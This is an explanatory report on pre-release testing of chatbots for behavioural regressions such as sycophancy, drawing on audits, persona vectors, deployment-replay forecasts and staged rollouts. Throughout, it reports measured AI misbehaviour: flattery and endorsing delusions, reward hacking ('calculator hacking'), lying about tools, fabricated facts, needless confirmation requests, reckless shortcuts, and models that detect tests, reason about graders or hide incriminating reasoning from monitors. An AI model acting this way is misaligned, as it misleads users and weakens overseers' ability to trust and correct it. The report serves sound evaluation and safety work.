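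A person checked 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 88. The grader was again Claude Sonnet 5, so that model's own results warrant some caution. Arguments about traffic lights that last 25 turns are rare in ordinary use, so these numbers are better for comparing models than for predicting everyday behaviour.

Praise for poor work needs a separate test, because the man with the job application never disagrees with anything. The *ELEPHANT* benchmark comes closer to testing this. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), its graders look for answers that validate the user's feelings and views, avoid giving clear guidance, or accept the user's account of a situation without question. But these scores don't measure whether the model can tell a user that a letter is bad. Testers could find out by collecting work whose faults experts have already listed and submitting each piece twice,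 once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model finds five faults in a letter when it is presented as a stranger's and only two when it is presented as the user's, the gap is a fair measure of flattery that doesn't require anyone to judge how much warmth is too much.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests how models behave when false beliefs build up over a long conversation. It uses real transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm after using chatbots, cut into 589 extracts of up to 20 messages. At each user message, the model under test sees the real conversation so far and writes the next reply, which a second model checks for 16 kinds of behaviour. The new reply never enters the conversation, so every model faces the same history.

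Moore and colleagues tested models on conversation extracts that they chose because they contained harmful behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's delusion, at a rate of 32%, compared with about 50% for its successor GPT-4o and 16% for the much later GPT-5.4. A developer who had run this test when GPT-4o was new would have seen a clear regression. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the extracts, the rate at which replies failed to discourage suicidal users from self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Because of how the extracts were chosen, none of these rates is typical of ordinary use, and the grader's verdicts matched those of human annotators only 78% of the time.

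### Having one model audit another

These benchmarks each test for a fault that somebody already had in mind. Automated audits search more widely. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher describes a scenario in a paragraph. In one example, the user believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip, and sounds a little paranoid without saying anything clearly implausible. A model called the auditor plays the user, adapts to the tested model's replies, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 qualities, and researchers read the worst transcripts.

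Anthropic first ran *Petri* on 14 models, using 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for safest, and Sonnet 4.5 stood out for rarely encouraging users' delusions. Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since.

Testing with simulated users and AI judges has fairly well documented errors. The simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users and asked almost six times as many questions. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, and GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards OpenAI's models. Anthropic therefore averaged the results over five auditors and five judges, which reduces the bias but doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges make.

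Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of scenarios to 181 and added a filter that rejects implausible messages before the tested model sees them. The filter and rewritten scenarios together roughly halved how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked the temptation, which was less obvious in the more realistic scenarios. A better score can mean that the test has become weaker, so a developer should run the old and new models through the same version of the test.

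The third version of *Petri*, from 2026, has an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains *Petri*, developed it with the UK's AI Security Institute. Dish tests a model inside the software that customers use, with its real system prompt and tools. This should catch some faults that come from the software and prompts around a model, such as the instruction that made Claude Code's answers worse.

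Once an audit has found a behaviour, the developer needs to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and reports the share of conversations in which it clearly appears. The researchers used the tool to measure behaviours including delusional sycophancy in 16 models. To check the tool, they secretly instructed ten models to behave oddly, each in a different way. The tool distinguished nine of them from normal versions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the normal version did so just as much.

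The judge's scores correlated well with human ones (0.86 on 40 transcripts), but the results depended heavily on which model played the user. One of the odd models grew steadily more peppy during a conversation, which is close to the kind of change this report is about. Its score differed from the normal version's by about 6 points out of 10 when some models played the user, but by 1 point when GPT-5 did.

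In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a test closer to a real pre-launch review. A person working with an automated auditor correctly identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. A flattering model doesn't hide its flattery either, but sabotage is much easier to recognise than somewhat excessive agreeableness.

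### Looking inside the network

Anthropic's "persona vectors" are an attempt to detect a change in character without relying on what a grader notices. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers instruct the model to answer some questions sycophantically and then to answer the same questions plainly. They average the activations over the words of each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

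$$v = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar{a}_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert \bar{a}_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar{a}_{\text{plain}} \rVert}$$

The result, $v$, is a direction in the space of activations. A new answer's score is $\bar{a} \cdot v$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average of the answer's activations. The score measures how far the answer lies in the sycophantic direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) credits the original 2025 work with showing that such vectors can both monitor and alter a model's traits. Developers could also score training examples this way and set aside the most sycophantic ones before training.

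*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies the idea during training. It takes directions for seven traits, including sycophancy, from the model before retraining begins, and measures each copy saved during retraining against them. A developer could see a drift and stop the update before it is finished. Some evidence suggests that the directions last long enough for this. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers took a sycophancy direction from very early in a model's training and added it to the finished model's activations, which made the model more sycophantic.

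A direction that can push a model towards sycophancy may still be poor at detecting it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether a sycophancy direction could distinguish advice that challenged the user from advice that did not. Given one answer of each kind, the direction ranked them correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the equivalent test for contemptuous answers, a direction for impoliteness was correct 98% of the time.

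At present, a high reading for sycophancy in a model's activations is a good reason to look at the model's answers, but a low one is not much reassurance. One reason may be that sycophancy takes several forms. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that a single direction in the activations can increase or reduce sycophancy in general but cannot separate its kinds. The choice of prompts also matters. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models drifted from their usual assistant character when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, and stayed close to it when users asked for technical explanations.

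### When an expert thinks something is off

Experienced model designers at OpenAI also talk to each new version before launch, which the company calls "vibe checks". An expert can follow up on an odd reply straight away and can notice a quality that nobody has defined yet. But such impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores, as when some of OpenAI's testers remarked before an update in April 2025 that the model "feels slightly off".

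A blind comparison would help the team use a tester's vague sense that a new version is worse. Each tester talks to the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Before seeing any scores or talking to colleagues, they write down which one they would rather not release, how sure they are, and which passages bothered them. If the versions were equally good, the chance that nine or more of ten testers would pick the new one as worse is about 1%. For eight or more, it is about 5%. A result like that is evidence of a change for the worse even if none of the testers can explain it. The team can then turn the marked passages into prompts for a larger test and count how often the behaviour that bothered testers appears.

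Testers often disagree about individual replies. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade the same ChatGPT replies for eight behaviours, including sycophancy, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.41. One tester's concern is therefore worth following up even if another tester doesn't share it.

### How large the test has to be

Suppose that a developer runs 500 prompts on the old version and another 500 on the new one. The old version gives 40 sycophantic answers (8%) and the new one gives 60 (12%). The 95% interval, roughly the range of true changes that fit this result, is

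$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500}} = 0.04 \pm 0.037$$

The true rise could be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.7 percentage points. This range only just excludes zero, and the test could easily have missed the rise. If the true rise is 4 points, a test of this size will produce an interval above zero only 56% of the time.

Running the same 500 prompts on both versions helps a lot, because some prompts invite flattery from any model and that variation cancels out. Only the prompts on which the versions differ now matter. Suppose that 30 prompts get a sycophantic answer from both versions, 30 from the new one only and 10 from the old one only. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the interval becomes

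$$\frac{30 - 10}{500} \pm \frac{1.96}{500}\sqrt{30 + 10 - \frac{(30-10)^2}{500}} = 0.04 \pm 0.025$$

| Test | 95% interval for the rise, in points | Chance of detecting a true rise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 different prompts for each version | 0.3 to 7.7 | 56% |
| The same 500 prompts for both | 1.5 to 6.5 | 89% |
| 2,000 different prompts for each version | 2.1 to 5.9 | 99% |
| The same 2,000 prompts for both | 2.8 to 5.2 | Nearly 100% |

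Reusing prompts takes no extra work, so there is rarely a good reason not to do it. Adding prompts helps only if they cover new situations. A developer learns little more from two thousand rewordings of 50 situations than from the 50 situations themselves.

An unreliable grader makes the change harder to detect. If it catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured rates become 11% and 14%. The measured rise is then only 3 points, and with 500 different prompts for each version, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

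Testing many behaviours at once creates false alarms. With 36 unrelated scores, a developer would see at least one apparent change for the worse about 60% of the time even if nothing had changed. Repeating any failed test on new prompts is a better response than ignoring small changes.

### Why test suites still miss regressions

The simplest reason testing misses a fault is that nobody wrote a test for it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, but its launch process had no specific test for it. Other faults are harder to foresee. One of OpenAI's reward signals once encouraged a chatbot to mention goblins too often, which few people would think to check for.

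Developers also test changes separately and then ship them together. Suppose an update combines five changes, and each makes the model sycophantic 1 percentage point more often. A test with 500 different prompts per version will almost always miss a rise that small, so each change passes, and the finished update is 5 points worse, or more if the changes reinforce each other. The developer has to test the combined update and, if it fails, remove one change at a time to find the cause.

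The tests may also omit the conditions that trigger a fault. Most use short conversations with no memory of the user, although both long histories and stored profiles can make models more agreeable. Even Kirgis and colleagues, who tested the real ChatGPT website, used temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes memory, so a team could test every line of the document without switching memory on. Running 500 prompts with and without a stored profile, and with and without a long history, takes 2,000 answers per version, which is few for a company that handles a billion exchanges a day.

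Even from a test that covers all this, a developer cannot tell how often users will run into a fault. OpenAI built some of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. If sycophantic answers rise from 8% to 12% on a set of difficult prompts, the developer knows that the model has changed. The rate in real conversations could still be far lower, or it could be higher if the prompts leave out the situations where people most want to hear that they are right.

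## Replaying past conversations with the unreleased model

A developer with a chatbot already in use can estimate how often a new model will show a fault by taking real conversations with the current model and having the new one write the replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compares the forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

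### How the replay works

Suppose that a man has been talking to the current model about a sore knee, and his fourth message asks whether he can run a race on Saturday. The developer deletes the current model's answer and everything after it, then gives the rest to the unreleased model, which writes its own answer. The full method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message.
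2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The team fixes a set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour it wants to track. A grader model applies them to every new reply, and the share that it flags is the forecast.
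5. After release, the grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The fifth step makes the method testable. Unlike a score on a set of difficult prompts, a forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 can turn out to be wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The team removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well use temporary chats for private matters, so the sample could have too few of the conversations in which a bad answer does the most harm.

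GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging users to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

### Predicting the direction of a change

Williams and colleagues first asked whether the simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. That test covers nine of the 20 categories, so the three updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave 27 cases to compare.

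In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did in 7. Three of the six that the difficult prompts missed were about extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores stayed at zero and couldn't reflect the changes in real use, which were by factors of 2.5 to 18.

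In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is close to chance. These errors matter less, because a small change in a rare fault is rarely a reason to stop a release. But a developer can't tell before release which rates will change a lot, so the figure of 12 out of 13 overstates how much it could have trusted any particular forecast.

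### Predicting the rate

Forecasting how often a fault will occur is harder. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly recorded in advance how it would judge its forecasts. One comparison was with the assumption that every fault would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The simulation did not beat that assumption (p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate in predicting the direction of change but omits this result.

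The table gives half of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
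| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as predicted. Others were badly wrong. Calculator hacking, a minor deception described below, was 21 times as common as forecast. Emotional reliance was forecast to fall slightly but rose to two and a half times its old rate.

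The overall result depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20, and it would have been ahead on the team's own scoring rule without its poor forecast for fabricated facts. The simulation may still be useful, but it had not yet proved better than the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change.

Increases matter most for a launch decision. Seven of the 20 behaviours became roughly 1.5 times as common or more. If OpenAI had investigated every behaviour whose forecast was at least 1.5 times GPT-5.2's actual rate, it would have investigated only one of the seven, lying about tools. Comparing the forecast with a simulation of GPT-5.2 would have worked better, because errors that affect both simulations largely cancel. That comparison would have added hate and extremism, although the extremism figures are based on a handful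 of replies.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some of these faults are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes.

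### Which forecasts came before the release

The team froze the forecasts in the table on 20 April 2026, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. It had recorded an earlier set on 6 March, before the model's release, and then improved the simulation. The March forecasts beat neither the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) nor the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

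The April forecasts did beat the difficult prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its analysis. Both had favoured the simulation, and correcting them weakened that result to p = 0.047. To its credit, the team disclosed all of this. But the one set of forecasts that OpenAI could have used to decide whether to launch GPT-5.4 was no better than the alternatives by the team's own test.

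OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, said the early estimates suggested that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then each became about three times as common. Both still occurred in well under 1% of replies, so whether the statement was wrong depends on whether "significant" refers to the relative increase or the resulting rate.

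### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 replays conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it replays its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

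The first fraction on the right measures the effect of the different conversations, and the second measures the effect of an imperfect simulation. Williams and colleagues found that the imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

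This is fairly good news, because a developer can improve its simulation but can't control what people will talk about. OpenAI seems to have made progress. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. But that figure covers only the second fraction. OpenAI could not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, because it had changed the simulation too much.

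The precision of any forecast is also limited. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain some of that variation, and shifts in what people ask about could explain more. A developer should therefore replay its most recent conversations and not read much into a small predicted change.

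### Finding a fault that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool as a calculator, then behaved as though it had searched the web. This is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. OpenAI had no test for this behaviour, which would have been hard to anticipate.

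The team later ran its automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, and the audit found the behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that replays can reveal faults that were absent from the original conversations. In this case, people had asked GPT-5 ordinary questions, and the misbehaviour appeared when the new model answered them.

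However, this is only one success, and the team itself calls it limited evidence. The team already knew that the fault existed, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

How rare can a new fault be before an audit is likely to miss it? The study assumes that the audit will notice any fault that turns up at least ten times. It allows for up to ten new kinds of fault and accepts a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each:

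$$\Pr[\text{fewer than 10 cases in } N \text{ conversations}] \le 0.005$$

This requires the expected number of cases to be about 20. With $N = 700{,}000$, the rarest fault the audit can reliably find therefore occurs in about 20 of every 700,000 replies, or 2.9 per 100,000. In a chatbot with a billion exchanges a day, a fault at this rate would occur about 29,000 times a day.

This calculation used the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 that the team audited after release. With 200,000 conversations, about as many as the study had from GPT-5.2, the same rule gives a floor of 10 per 100,000. The floor is lower for a known fault, because the grader has instructions for it, and OpenAI puts it at about one case in 200,000 messages.

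The assumption that ten cases are enough to reveal a problem is optimistic for flattery, because ten slightly too admiring replies probably won't stand out among hundreds of thousands of friendly ones.

### Estimating rarer failures

Replaying more conversations lets a developer detect rarer faults, but very rare ones require a very large number of conversations. To expect 20 cases of a fault that occurs once in ten million replies, a developer would have to replay 200 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations in which a fault is most likely, then correcting for the oversampling.

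Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of conversations involve someone in distress, and that the new model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 of those and never anywhere else. The true rate is one in a million. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would probably contain no cases. If the developer instead replays 100,000 conversations with people in distress and 100,000 others, it should find about ten cases in the first group and none in the second. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives

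$$0.01 \times \frac{10}{100{,}000} + 0.99 \times \frac{0}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is correct. But finding no cases among 100,000 ordinary conversations only rules out rates above about 3 in 100,000, and that is 30 times the total that the developer has just calculated. The method works if the developer is right about where the fault occurs. It gives little protection against a fault in an unexpected place.

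Another approach estimates how likely a model is to misbehave, even on prompts where it has so far behaved well. A prompt that produces a safe answer in one test might produce a dangerous one once in 100,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for individual prompts and found that the highest values grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. This let them extrapolate from a small set of prompts to one up to a thousand times as large. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that choosing inputs that make a rare output more likely, then correcting for that choice, worked better than plain sampling, though they studied very small models. *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (Angell and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem.

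None of this helps if a new ability creates a danger that never came up in old conversations. If the new model can send emails and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no requests to send one.

### Models that use tools

An agent that writes code may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, changing them and contacting other computers. Replaying such a task with live tools could cause the damage the developer wants to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses.

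Simulated responses are easy to spot if the model producing them has little information. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was that day, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

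OpenAI used this method on its own employees' coding tasks before releasing GPT-5.5. The new model misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though almost always in minor ways. For instance, it sometimes started changing things when the user had only asked a question. A test that looked only at finished code could easily have missed this.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

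A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make any test misleading. OpenAI says it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests are. In the study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read finished conversations and judged whether each was a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests largely involved homework or people trying out what the model could do.

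The team also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the answer. GPT-5.2 did this in 62% to 76% of alignment tests but in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in the replays was close to the rate in real conversations.

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a real release, the new model has to continue a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and it might recognise the replay from the change in style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are reassuring on this point, since the rate at which GPT-5.4 reasoned that it was being tested was 2.7 per 100,000 replies when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and 2.2 per 100,000 in real use.

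Newer models show more signs of suspecting that they are being tested. Transformer, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra referred to being tested much more often than its predecessor did, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made Apollo's tests less useful. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version showed still more signs of this awareness. Replays are probably the best available answer to the problem, since they contain few of the usual cues that reveal a test, but nobody has published evidence that they will keep working on models that detect subtler cues.

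A related weakness is that the graders detect many forms of deception by reading the model's reasoning, where models are revealing less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra may well behave better, but some of the drop could be because the monitor has less evidence to read. According to Transformer, Tomek Korbak, one of the simulation study's main contributors, is "deeply worried" that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

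### Whether replays could catch a change in personality

The study did not include sycophancy among its 20 categories, so it provides no direct evidence that replays would catch a chatbot that had begun to flatter its users. Flattery is easier to grade than deception in one respect, though, because it appears in the reply itself.

Testing for sycophancy this way would be fairly easy. OpenAI describes the method as suitable for any property of a model in use, and sycophancy is far more common than the faults in the study. As with a fixed set of prompts, 2,000 conversations would be plenty to detect a rise from 8% to 12%, given a reasonably accurate grader. The conversations would also include the bad poems, business plans and family quarrels that people bring to a chatbot, in a variety that no team of test writers could match.

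A harder problem is that each replay produces only one reply. Everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model, whose tone has shaped what the user wrote. If the old model told a woman that her plan to confront her sister was unwise, she may have softened the plan by her next message, and the new model then replies to the softened version. If the new model had been there from the start, it might have praised the original plan, and by the tenth message it might have been helping her draft a letter that ended the relationship. A replay can detect a single flattering reply but can't show how a hundred of them would affect a person over a month.

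OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its estimates in early experiments. That may be true of disallowed content, which a grader can usually recognise in one reply, but it is less likely to be true of effects that build up over time.

The closest thing in the study to such an effect is emotional reliance, and the forecast for it was one of the worst. OpenAI also runs separate tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Before its release, GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on all of these tests. In real use, however, it encouraged emotional reliance 32.1 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 12.6 for GPT-5.2. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so a model could improve with them and get worse with ordinary people. Some of the rise may also come from a change in who was talking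 to the model. Either way, a developer who had both the forecast and the test results would have expected no problem.

For personality, replays are therefore most useful as a check on tone. A developer could add a grader for sycophancy, sample long conversations separately, and simulate both models so that shared errors cancel when the results are compared. Measuring slow effects on users would still require another method.

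### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own product. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had several OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

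The old WildChat conversations worked surprisingly well. In the main study's comparison, estimates based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, replaying them also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, and it reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. When the grader could not read the model's reasoning, as outsiders usually can't, the estimates became only somewhat worse on average, though those for concealed uncertainty became much worse.

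WildChat is much weaker on behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in other categories. The sample is also very poorly suited to studying the slow effects of a flattering chatbot, because two-thirds of its conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the WildChat conversations and asked an OpenAI model to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from *Petri*, Anthropic's automated audit, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because *Petri* tests for dramatic misconduct in invented scenarios, while WildChat is full of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may largely be measuring general quality. If so, the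 agreement is weaker evidence that either test measures misalignment than it first appears.

Outsiders usually get access to a model only on its release day, which is too late to prevent anything. But if they replayed the same few thousand conversations every week, they could notice an unannounced update, at least to the API version.

### Inventing the customers

A company without millions of suitable conversations can simulate the users as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for an agent that helps customers with their bank cards. A simulator called Snowglobe generates both the customers' replies to the agent and the responses of the bank's systems. Conversations can therefore develop differently with each version of the agent, which replaying a single reply doesn't allow. Two of the authors work for Guardrails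 AI, which makes Snowglobe.

To check the simulator, the team compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions that the bank had already used. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The paper calls the correlation between the two sets of scores high (0.74), but with only four versions, a random ranking would agree with the real one at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, a language model prompted only to play the customer, ranked the best version last.

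The simulated customers also wrote too much. Among real customers, 89% wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Bank staff who read transcripts without knowing their source recognised 70% of the simulated conversations as simulated.

Even so, the simulation found real problems. Nubank tried 29 configurations of cheaper, openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The most promising one failed to retrieve a card's status properly in 35% of conversations, compared with 2% for the model it was meant to replace. Engineers reduced these failures by rewriting the prompt before any customer used the new model. In a later live trial, the share of customers who resolved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

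In an earlier live trial, an agent that the team had developed with the simulator raised the bank's customer recommendation score by 37 points compared with an older agent. The older agent could do less, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the simulator. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulated scores to discard bad candidates, not to forecast real scores, and leave small or ambiguous differences for trials with real customers.

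## Trying the model on a few people first

Replays and simulated customers don't show how real people respond to a new model over time, so a developer has to let some people use it to find out. Developers usually start with staff, then move to invited testers, volunteers, a random sample of users, and finally a growing share of everyone. None of the early groups closely resembles the public, so a model can do well with all of them and still behave badly with the next group.

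### Staff

Staff make sensible first users because they know the model is unfinished, they give it real work, and the developer can withdraw their access within minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access in response and later restored it.

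A short trial with a few staff may find much less than wider use does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, describes a 24-hour check before most staff could use the model for agentic work. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments and found no evidence of hidden goals, and staff began using the model widely in late February. Monitoring then found a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions that took reckless shortcuts to finish a task. The 24-hour check had missed the most worrying kinds. Anthropic explains that these were rare enough that finding them took many transcripts, and that the deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. The small group also tried the model in fewer settings. Every small trial has this problem, because limiting the number of people a model can harm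 also limits the variety of things they do with it.

Staff notice how a model communicates as well as the mistakes it makes. Many Anthropic employees complained that early versions of a model wrote in dense jargon that even experts struggled to follow, and the final version was largely better. But people at an AI company probably use a new model mostly for programming and research. Few will discuss personal problems, such as a failing marriage, with an experimental chatbot on a system their employer monitors. Before widening access, the developer should therefore check what staff talked about, because a trial in which 95% of conversations concerned code provides very little evidence about whether the model flatters users.

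### Invited testers and selected organisations

A developer can choose outside testers for what they know. A therapist can judge whether a reply would help someone in distress, and a teacher can judge whether praise for an essay is honest. There are rarely enough of them to find an uncommon fault, however. If a fault occurs in a share $r$ of replies, the chance that $n$ independent replies contain no case is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible:

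$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 25 testers receive 200 replies each and see no case of a fault, its true rate could still be 3 in 5,000, or 60 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 32.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4's encouragement of emotional reliance. At that rate, a pilot of 5,000 replies would contain no cases about one time in five. One or two cases would not be enough to show that the rate had risen.

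The formula also assumes that testers recognise the fault and report it. The outside partners in Anthropic's small pilot reported no serious incidents of the kind that monitoring had found among staff. Early customers may also not be looking for faults in a model's manner, because a customer deciding whether to buy a model will naturally test what it can do first. A developer who wants to know about its manner therefore has to ask. The customer feedback Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Fable 5, was about its abilities. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported that the model had compressed months of engineering into days, though companies choose such comments for publicity.

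Sometimes a developer stops at this stage on purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software and did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which would help attackers as much as defenders. Partners were allowed to use it only for cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company extended access to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements.

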